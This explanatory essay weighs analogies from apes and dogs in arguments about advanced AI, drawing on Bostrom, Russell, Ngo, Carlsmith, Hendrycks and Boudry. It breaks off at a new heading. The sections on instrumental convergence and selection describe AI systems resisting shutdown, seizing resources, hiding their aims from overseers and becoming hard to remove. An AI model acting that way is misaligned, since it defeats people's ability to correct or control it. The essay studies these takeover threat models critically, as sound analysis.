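# Chimpanzees, dogs and advanced AI: what analogies from other species can and cannot establish

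## What is being compared, and how an argument by analogy works

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence often reason from how humans relate to other animals. If AI systems surpass humans, the most capable species on Earth, one of the few precedents is how stronger species have treated weaker ones. The usual examples are chimpanzees and gorillas, which are mostly cited as a warning, and dogs, which are mostly cited as reassurance.

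Three terms recur in these arguments. A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. People could live well and still be disempowered, just as a gorilla in a well-run reserve may be well fed and live to old age but have no say in whether the reserve stays open.

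Two animals supply four comparisons, since each animal can stand either for humanity or for AI.

| Comparison | Humans stand where these stood | AI stands where these stood | What people use it to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outmatched ape | Chimpanzees and gorillas | Humans | A less capable species loses control of its future |
| The home-raised chimpanzee | The family that takes in the infant | The chimpanzee | A creature can seem tame while it is small and turn dangerous when it is strong |
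| The bred dog | The breeders | The dog | People can turn a dangerous animal into a friendly one |
| The kept dog | The dog | The owner | A weaker species can live well beside a stronger one |

The outmatched ape analogy is better known as computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" or AI researcher Richard Ngo's "second species argument."

These comparisons often address different questions. The outmatched ape and the kept dog both start from a world in which AI already has the upper hand, and they differ over how the weaker side fares. The home-raised chimpanzee and the bred dog concern whether people can shape what an AI system is disposed to do while they are still in charge of it. So anyone who answers a warning about gorillas by pointing to dogs has to say whether the dog stands for AI or for humanity. The reply could mean that a powerful AI system need not be hostile in the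 first place, or that humans could live comfortably under a stronger species, as dogs can. A person could reasonably believe one of these claims and doubt the other.

### The form of the argument

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A familiar case, called the source, resembles the case in question, called the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, therefore the target has that feature too, or something like it. In all four comparisons above, the source is a relation between humans and an animal, and the target is a relation between humans and AI. The conclusion of such an argument goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when every premise is true.

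The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. On that definition, a relevant objection to comparing AI systems with dogs would be that some relation between breeders and dogs does not hold between AI developers and their systems. Physical differences between dogs and computer programs would not be an objection.

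People argue by analogy when they lack a stronger argument. In a review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people therefore use them in fields they do not yet understand well. Superintelligence is such a field, because nobody has had a superintelligent system to study.

A case from astronomy shows the parts at work. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets resemble the Earth in several ways, and he concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in a book of 1966, introduced a way of setting out such arguments in two columns. For the single case of Mars, Reid's comes out like this:

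| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Is subject to gravity | Is subject to gravity |
| Supports life | *May support life* |

Each row compares the planets with each other, and Hesse called these relations horizontal. Each column lists the features of a single planet, and she called the relations between those features vertical. The problem with Reid's argument is in the left-hand column. He knew that the Earth turns on its axis and supports life, but to infer life from rotation, he needed some reason to think the two are connected. His list also leaves out air, water and temperature.

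Later philosophers disagreed about how bad this was. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about which properties might matter, while Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little. These judgements are compatible, because Mill was asking whether the argument made life on other planets probable, and Stebbing was asking whether it made the idea worth considering.

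John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. He called the ignorance that bothered Mill the neutral analogy, meaning everything people accept about the source without knowing whether it has a counterpart in the target. Reid's neutral analogy was enormous, and any comparison between an animal and a machine that nobody has built is bound to have a large one too.

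### Why a count of similarities settles nothing

Counting shared properties is the obvious way to judge the strength of an analogy, but Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises two difficulties with it. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they will agree in the next is 0.9, provided one knows a good deal about both. The first difficulty is that properties do not come in units, so the proportion changes with how one divides them up. The second is that the known properties are not a random sample, since the person making the argument lists the similarities and the critic lists the differences.

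Some similarities give no support to an argument by analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, share a logical structure, since both are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same. John Norton makes the same complaint in *The Material Theory of Induction* about the simple form of inference, which he calls "bare analogy", saying that it licenses far too much. Listing more ways in which a chatbot resembles a dog than ways in which it resembles a chimpanzee would not make the dog the better analogy.

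Hesse therefore set conditions on the vertical relations. Her causal condition requires the shared features to be causally connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to carry over to the target. Her no-essential-difference condition requires that nobody has shown the target to lack the properties and causal relations that matter most in the source. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and the model was fruitful. On Hesse's view, it became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

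Bartha broadly agrees with this requirement but finds it too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He had listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. He knew of no causal link between any of these and the attraction to points, only that they went together. His argument, which ended with a request for the experiment, was still reasonable. Bartha also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on what one is trying to infer.

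His own test has two parts. First, the source must show a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the shared features and the outcome. Second, we must have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and know of no difference that would break it, which he calls a critical disanalogy.

He illustrates the test with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. A critic might object that boxes have three dimensions and rectangles two. Whether this difference matters depends on why the result holds for rectangles. One proof uses the fact that the product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when the numbers are equal. A rectangle with sides *a* and *b* has area *ab*, and a fixed perimeter fixes *a* + *b*,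 so the area is greatest when *a* = *b*. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, a fixed surface area fixes *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. The product of those three terms is *a*²*b*²*c*², the square of the volume, so the volume is greatest when the three terms are equal, which makes the box a cube. The same fact about products proves both results, so the extra dimension does not undermine the analogy.

Arguments about animals and AI rarely come with proofs, but they still have to explain what produced the outcome among the apes or the dogs before anyone can tell which differences matter. Ancient anatomists went wrong by skipping this step. They seldom dissected human bodies and relied on the four-footed animals whose insides they thought were most like ours, so they made many mistakes that their successors had to correct.

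Norton doubts that even the improved tests amount to a general method. In his view, rules never fully capture the judgement involved, and each good analogy rests on particular facts about the case. This dispute is important in the philosophy of science, but it matters less for someone weighing a comparison between dogs and AI, because Hesse, Bartha and Norton all direct the reader to the facts about how each case works rather than to a list of resemblances.

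### Possible, likely, or produced by the same cause

Stebbing and Mill could both be right about Reid because an analogy can support conclusions of very different strength. The conclusion may be that something is possible, that it is likely, or that the cause that produced it in the source will also operate in the target.

An analogy can show that something is possible. A single real case refutes the claim that a thing never happens, though it doesn't show how likely that thing is. This kind of argument, called an existence proof, requires that the case happened as described and that the disputed claim is general enough for the case to count against it. Extending the possibility to a new target also requires that no known difference rules it out. In 1993, the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica to argue for the possibility of simple life on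 Mars. The microbes show that a frozen landscape is not by itself fatal to life, but they don't show whether Mars has any.

Bartha distinguishes a hypothesis that is merely possible from one that has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. A good analogy often establishes the second, slightly stronger status. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain as morphine does. The resemblance justified testing his guess, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that he was right.

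One case cannot show that an outcome is **likely**, because it cannot give a rate. A claim about likelihood needs a reference class (the full set of comparable cases), a count of how many went each way, and some reason to think the new case is an ordinary member of the set. Whoever assembles the cases must do it without looking at how they turned out. Reid knew of only one inhabited planet, and it was the one he lived on, so his sample was highly unrepresentative. Someone who argues about AI from chimpanzees alone, or dogs alone, is in much the same position. The choice of animal also does the most damage to arguments about likelihood, and some critics would drop animal comparisons from the debate for that reason.

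Some arguments by analogy claim that the same cause produces the outcome in both the source and the target. The arguer must identify what caused the outcome in the source, show that the same cause or its equivalent is present in the target, and check that nothing in the target works against it. Galileo did all three with the moon. Through his telescope he saw points of light on its dark side, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountain tops catch the sun before the valleys do. He concluded that the moon has mountains and made a reasonable estimate of their height. The argument holds because light casts shadows on the moon as it does on Earth, however much the two bodies differ in other respects.

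In the ideal case, the conclusion follows with certainty. Suppose we know that an outcome *Q* depends only on a fixed list of factors, so that *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ). If source and target agree on every factor, they must agree on *Q*. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, who later named the gorilla problem, worked out this kind of rule in the 1980s. In one of their examples, two used cars of the same make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history will fetch the same price from the same buyer. As Bartha notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reason by analogy seldom have such a list. For example, researchers who test drugs on animals do not know every property that might matter, which is partly why they run the tests.

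Opposing causes are easy to overlook when checking an analogy, and a closer resemblance can weaken the inference if the shared feature counts against the conclusion. In McKay's comparison with Antarctic lakes, present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does, because it is also freezing. But cold works against life, and Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so ancient Mars is the better place to expect microbes.

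Establishing one of these conclusions does not necessarily establish the others. An insurer, for example, can know how often something happens without knowing its cause. A cause can also be present while the outcome stays unlikely, because something else usually prevents it. Knowing the cause has one practical advantage over knowing the rate, because people can then see what they would have to change.

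The example of pet dogs can be used for any of the three. A well-treated dog shows that a stronger species can be good to a weaker one. Whether this is usual depends on how humans have treated all the animals in their power, not only dogs. Whether an AI would have the same reason to be kind to humans depends on why people are kind to dogs.

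## The argument that a less capable species loses control of its future

Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas because of human mental abilities. The argument is that if machines surpass those abilities, they could decide what happens to humans. This worry is older than the comparison with apes. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said.

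In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared humans with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom argued that human fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. He added that humans have one advantage because they get to make the first move.

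In a talk the following year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued that the difference in brains behind all this is small. He compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo (whom Bostrom mistakenly called a chimpanzee) who had learned about 200 symbols. Their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, which Bostrom said is too short a time for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. He inferred that fairly minor changes to the brain must account for the difference between using broken-off branches and building intercontinental missiles, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could matter just as much.

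In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines (quoted in a Cato Institute review). In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans will therefore have to find a way to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

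Turing was making a prediction, while Russell is posing a problem that people might solve. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that humanity can choose its future, and chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, because of humanity's unique mental abilities. But he doesn't think that being surpassed in intelligence would be much cause for concern on its own, since there are many ways people might hope to stay in control. He is worried because the researchers working on those ways are finding them much harder than they expected.

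In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book.

### Four premises, and which of them apes support

Richard Ngo took the argument apart in the most useful way. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, warns that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and he calls this the second species argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks about as well as people or better.) He defends a version with four premises, and claims a significant chance that all of them will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

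1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours, in that they will aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The development of such systems will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The history of humans and apes bears most directly on whether such systems would gain control. It shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one, even when the less capable species is physically stronger and was there first. In his talk, Bostrom uses this history to answer the common claim that people could always switch off a dangerous machine. He says chimpanzees had good reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans can foresee threats and plan around them. He argues that a superintelligent system could do this better than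 humans can.

The comparison is weaker here than Bostrom suggests, because early humans did not depend on anything that chimpanzees could cut off, whereas AI systems run on chips and electricity that people own. Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments". Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, notes that Turing did not put much faith in this idea. Russell has none, because he thinks a superintelligent system would already have thought of it. He may be right, but his argument is about what very capable planners do, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds little support for it.

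Comparison with apes gives some indirect support to the claim that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans. If modest changes to an ape's brain produced a human one, there is no obvious reason to think that the human brain is the best possible. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objected that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees either, yet humans still control what happens to chimpanzees. So an AI system would not have to beat people at everything to displace them. None of this shows that engineers will build such a system, or when.

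The comparison with apes gives almost no support to the other two premises. In his conclusion, Ngo says that intelligence alone did not lead to human success, and that our ancestors would not have got anywhere without a "relentless drive to survive and thrive." Humans gained control through intelligence and drive together, so anyone who extends the comparison to AI has to show that an AI system would have something that plays the same role as that drive. Ngo's own reasons come from machine learning. He argues that many kinds of training reward systems for pursuing goals, and that some of those goals may become larger in scope when the system meets new situations.

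People and chimpanzees want the same land, so their interests conflict whether or not anyone intends it. But whether an AI system's goals will conflict with ours depends on how well its developers can shape them. Ngo is pessimistic because human desires are complex and existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. Ord thinks our values are too subtle to write down by hand, and that nobody is close to inferring them fully from people's behavior.

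Ngo also ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent systems, and next most confident that misaligned agents would gain control. He is less sure that their goals would conflict with ours, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The comparison with apes therefore best supports the part of the argument he already doubts least. He concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on treating machines like people, but he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

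The same gap appears in reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The comparison with apes is relevant only to the second question.

A person can doubt several of these premises and still take the argument seriously. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, in which humanity receives a message from space that aliens will land sometime in the next century. The message might be a hoax, and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to work hard to prepare. Ngo warns against taking this reasoning too far. If the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 percent, he says, the argument probably contains a basic confusion,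 which people should clear up before they try to make AI safer.

### What has happened to chimpanzees

The argument rests on the claim that humans control the fate of apes, and chimpanzees have fared badly under that control. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes the chimpanzee as Endangered. Commonly cited estimates put the wild population between about 170,000 and 300,000, though some surveys suggest it is larger. The range is wide because chimpanzees live in dense forest and surveyors mostly count their nests. In 2016 the IUCN moved the western subspecies up to Critically Endangered, after surveys pointed to a population decline of about 80 percent since 1990. Chimpanzees have disappeared from several countries where they used to live.

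Chimpanzees are threatened mainly by the loss of forest to farms, roads, mines and logging, by hunting for meat, and by disease, including respiratory infections they catch from people. In parts of central Africa, hunting is a more immediate threat than habitat loss. A female gives birth only about once every five or six years, so a group can shrink even if it loses just a few extra animals a year.

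Hardly any of this harm requires malice. It comes from people pursuing ordinary aims in places where chimpanzees also live, with far more power to change those places than the chimpanzees have. A farmer clears a hillside to grow food, and a mining company digs for ore. A hunter means to kill the animal, but usually for meat or money rather than out of hostility to chimpanzees. Some of the infections come from the researchers and tourists who are fondest of them.

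People who worry about AI care most about this part of the comparison. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025, Soares said that if AI systems do not care about people and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The record of the apes supports a weaker claim, that indifference can be enough to ruin a species' prospects. Chimpanzees are still alive after thousands of years beside humans, and their decline has depended on how much land people want, which might be a poor guide to how much of anything an AI system would want.

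Humans have also done a good deal to protect other apes. The treaty on international trade in endangered species bans commercial trade in wild chimpanzees, and nearly all the countries where they live protect them by law, though enforcement is often poor. In 2015 the United States extended endangered status to captive chimpanzees, and its National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop supporting biomedical research on them. Mountain gorillas have done better than chimpanzees. Their numbers have risen since the 1980s to a little over 1,000, with the help of park rangers and vets, and in 2018 the IUCN moved them from Critically Endangered to Endangered.

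So the more capable species does not always neglect the weaker one, and the argument has to account for the rangers who protect gorillas as well as the loggers who destroy their habitat. But the gorillas had no part in the decisions to protect them, and a different government or a war could reverse those decisions. Protection therefore counts against the claim that a less capable species must die out, but not against the claim that it loses control of its future. Russell and Ngo need only the second claim for their argument.

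### Carlsmith's reservations

Some people who share the worry think the comparison with apes does little to justify it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the argument that chimpanzees, given the choice and the power, should have been careful about building humans, and that humans should likewise be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight," and gives several reasons.

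Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. If greater intelligence were enough to give one species control over another, the natural world would be full of examples, but humans are roughly the only one. A defender of the argument can answer that the advantage in intelligence has to pass some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. That is plausible, but it replaces a general rule about intelligence with a claim about a particular kind of mind. The defender then has to explain what the threshold is and why an AI system would cross it.

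Human control over other species also has limits. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats, with little success in most places. Chimpanzees are easier to displace because they are large, breed slowly and live in a few shrinking forests. Humans are also large and breed slowly, but there are more than eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere, so it isn't clear whether their position relative to advanced AI would be more like that of chimpanzees or rats.

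Carlsmith then questions whether intelligence best explains the control humans have. A single human without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have been groups, such as countries and companies, using technology that nobody could have invented alone. If human power came mainly from accumulated culture, comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain, as Bostrom does with Witten and Kanzi, leaves out much of the cause. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, perhaps better than people can, so this doubt affects the explanation more than the danger.

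Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. In the terms of the previous section, this may be a critical disanalogy, because how the newcomer is created determines whether its goals conflict with those of the species that was there first. But he leaves open whether people's control will be good enough.

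Another difference is that apes did not create humans. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, but those ancestors were ours too. Living gorillas descend from one branch of that population and humans from another. No gorilla could ever have decided not to go ahead. The people who build AI have many chances to make that decision, and they can test a system, change it or decline to release it. This is the advantage Bostrom had in mind when he wrote that humans make the first move.

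It is less clear whether humans will use this advantage. Russell thinks competition makes this harder. He says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of an AI company who refused to release anything until the control problem was solved would lose the company's investors and go out of business, so each company will stop only if the others do. In February, Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell was warning of a risk of human extinction. If he is right about competition, humans have a choice that the ancestral apes did not, but they may find it very hard to make.

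Carlsmith thinks some of the worry survives all these reservations. Human abilities have transformed the planet on an unprecedented scale, and he finds it reasonable to be nervous about releasing much more of the same force. But the main argument of his report has six premises about incentives, the difficulty of alignment and the ways power-seeking could spread, and it does not rely on the comparison with chimpanzees. From these premises he estimated about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He described that estimate as highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10 percent.

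### Would an intelligent machine want power?

Some critics think the whole argument fails because humans wanted things before they had the means to reshape the world, and AI systems need not have similar wants. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. Animals that have such a wish, they said, got it from natural selection, and AI systems did not evolve that way. Russell quotes LeCun saying elsewhere that AI systems will not have destructive emotions such as jealousy, or an instinct for self-preservation, unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

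This is sound as a point about motives. A system could be brilliant at chemistry and have no interest in ruling anyone, and most people on the other side agree. They often cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

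But the apes were not harmed by a wish to dominate either. The farmer on the hillside wants land for a crop and has no ambition to rule over chimpanzees. The objection therefore counts against the view that AI systems would behave like rival warlords, but it is much weaker against the view that they would have goals and people would be in the way.

Instrumental convergence, the reply to Zador and LeCun, builds on this point. It is the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things. Suppose somebody asks a very capable system to solve a hard mathematical problem. More computing power would help, so the system has a reason to acquire it. If people switched the system off, the problem would stay unsolved, so it also has a reason to prevent that. In his talk, Bostrom extends this example until the system turns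 the whole planet into a computer, though he calls such stories cartoons. The system would have these reasons even though nobody had given it a fear of death or a love of power. Russell says that death isn't bad in itself for a machine, but that a dead machine would find it hard to achieve its objective.

Ord adds that if a system had reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, it could also predict that people would interfere, and so it would have a reason to hide what it was doing until they could no longer put up much resistance. Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an ordinary industrial accident because a capable system that sought power would be working against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

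The reply is a good one, but it applies only to systems that make plans in pursuit of an objective and understand how power would help them. A calculator does neither, however good it is at arithmetic. Carlsmith limits his version to agents that are strategic enough and plan in the right sort of way, and he presents it as a hypothesis. The argument therefore still depends on Ngo's premise that AI systems will be agents with large-scale goals, the premise he was least sure of. Power can also be useful without being worth seizing. A system with a modest task might finish it sooner by asking for help than by fighting its owners, particularly if it could lose.

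Russell's own work shows that a system's design matters. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. *If We Succeed* proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. For such a machine, someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that it is doing something the person doesn't want, so it has no incentive to resist. On this view, LeCun is right that the dangerous tendencies are not part of intelligence as such. But LeCun expects these tendencies only if engineers build them in, while Russell expects them from any capable machine with a fixed objective.

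The comparison with apes can't settle that disagreement, because nobody designed the human drives that harmed them. Russell's alternative, a machine that learns what people want by watching them, is unfinished. It has to allow for how often people act against their own wishes. If it watched someone lose a chess game through a blunder and assumed the player was perfectly rational, it might infer that the player wanted to lose.

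## The argument that AI can be made friendly as dogs were

Zador and LeCun thought AI systems would have no wish to dominate because, unlike animals, they did not evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems do evolve, and that evolution will tend to make them selfish. The fullest version of the comparison with dogs, in which humans are the breeders and AI is the dog, is a reply to Hendrycks.

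### Why evolution might make AI systems selfish

Natural selection can occur without DNA or living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that it needs only three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), each generation must resemble the one before it (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Early ones such as Netscape could do little more than show static pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and users moved to whichever worked best. Internet Explorer lost so many users that Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

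AI systems meet the conditions easily. Companies build many different ones, they base new systems on old ones or reuse the same data and designs, and customers adopt some far more widely than others.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a creature's own information at the expense of others, whatever the creature intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by a rival, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. The genes of lions that kill these cubs would soon outcompete a gene that made lions care for every cub. Hendrycks also counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

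He thinks competition between companies would favour such behaviour. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, the rival's agent has more options. It will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, if one system is easy to switch off, and another is so much a part of daily operations that switching it off would be very expensive, people will switch off the easy one more often. Over time, more of the surviving systems will be hard to remove.

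Nobody in these examples wants a dangerous system, and the systems need not plan anything. The argument therefore differs from instrumental convergence, which concerns what a planner with a goal would have reason to do. Hendrycks's argument requires only that people copy some systems more often than others. He expects the process to be fast, because a human generation takes decades and an AI generation might take minutes.

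Evolution has produced kindness as well. Vampire bats regurgitate blood to feed members of their group that found none that night. Hendrycks doubts that any of the mechanisms that usually explain such behaviour would protect people from AI systems. Animals do favours for those who can return them, but people would have little to offer a far more capable system. Animals also help their relatives, and an AI system's nearest relatives would be other AI systems. People are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, he points out, and nobody would want AI systems to treat people as people treat cows.

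### The breeder's reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they treat these as a minimum and argue that populations that meet them can still be more or less Darwinian. They take this idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how closely offspring resemble their parents and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, many small random variations pass from parents to offspring and nobody steers the result. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they reproduce but do not vary.

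On this view, AI development is far from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent merge instead of branching like a family tree. Engineers make large, deliberate changes rather than waiting for copying errors. Most importantly, people can both design the variants and choose which ones survive. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of survivors matters more, since a breeder can achieve a lot with variations that arise by chance.

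Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. To argue that AI systems undergo it, he uses Lewontin's three conditions, which selective breeding meets as well as evolution in the wild. To argue that it makes creatures selfish, he relies on lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, because puppies differ, they take after their parents, and the breeder lets only some of them reproduce, yet most breeds are friendly to people.

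Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. People have generally killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least stopped them from breeding, so dogs that were aggressive towards people tended to leave fewer descendants. This selection could be as harsh as selection in the wild, but it favoured docility instead of aggression.

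Dogs are a counterexample to the claim that a contest for survival always produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich also make the more ambitious argument that dogs became friendly because people controlled their breeding and wanted friendly dogs. For AI to become friendly in the same way, people must control which systems get copied, prefer the harmless ones, and be able to tell which those are.

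When they wrote their paper, the two philosophers thought people had full control over copying. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, and GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate variations and automatically keep the best ones, but a person still decides whether to launch or abandon the result.

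Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a harder case, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In this system, AI coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that score well on programming tests produce more versions. Boudry still calls this breeding, because people chose the tests. This fits the biologists' definition, though choosing a test gives people control only over what it measures.

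### What the breeders want

Hendrycks anticipated the reply about breeding in an appendix, where he says the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not much use here because the people nominally doing the selecting often have little choice. A company that picks the most competitive system may not be picking the one it considers safest. If a company breeds selfishness out of its systems and they perform worse as a result, it will lose customers. He therefore regards nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection.

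Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to two industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines have competed for decades, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards.

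They admit that a regulator can list the main ways a reactor might fail but can't do the same for general-purpose AI, which has too many uses, and that engineers understand aircraft far better than AI developers understand their own systems. But they reply that breeders also had limited understanding. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes and judged animals by how they looked and behaved. This sometimes led to bad results, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but it did not make breeding blind selection.

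The airline example counts against the view that competition must favour dangerous products. But it gives limited reassurance about AI, because a plane crash is obvious and hurts the airline, whereas some of the traits that worry Hendrycks could be good for business. For instance, a company might gladly sell a system that its customers cannot do without, and they might not notice how dependent they had become until they tried to stop using it.

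Many people besides the original developer help select AI systems. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

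Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and no central plan. Those breeders wanted different things, so they produced many kinds of dog. He thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. If somebody breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

This account excludes blind evolution, but it also removes much of the reassurance that people take from dogs. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe." Breeders have produced dogs for fighting, and some are dangerous even to their owners. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would also have domesticated them in the technical sense. So the comparison supports the claim that AI systems will tend to have the traits their selectors reward, and whether those traits are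 friendly depends on the selectors.

### Can a breeder detect a hidden motive?

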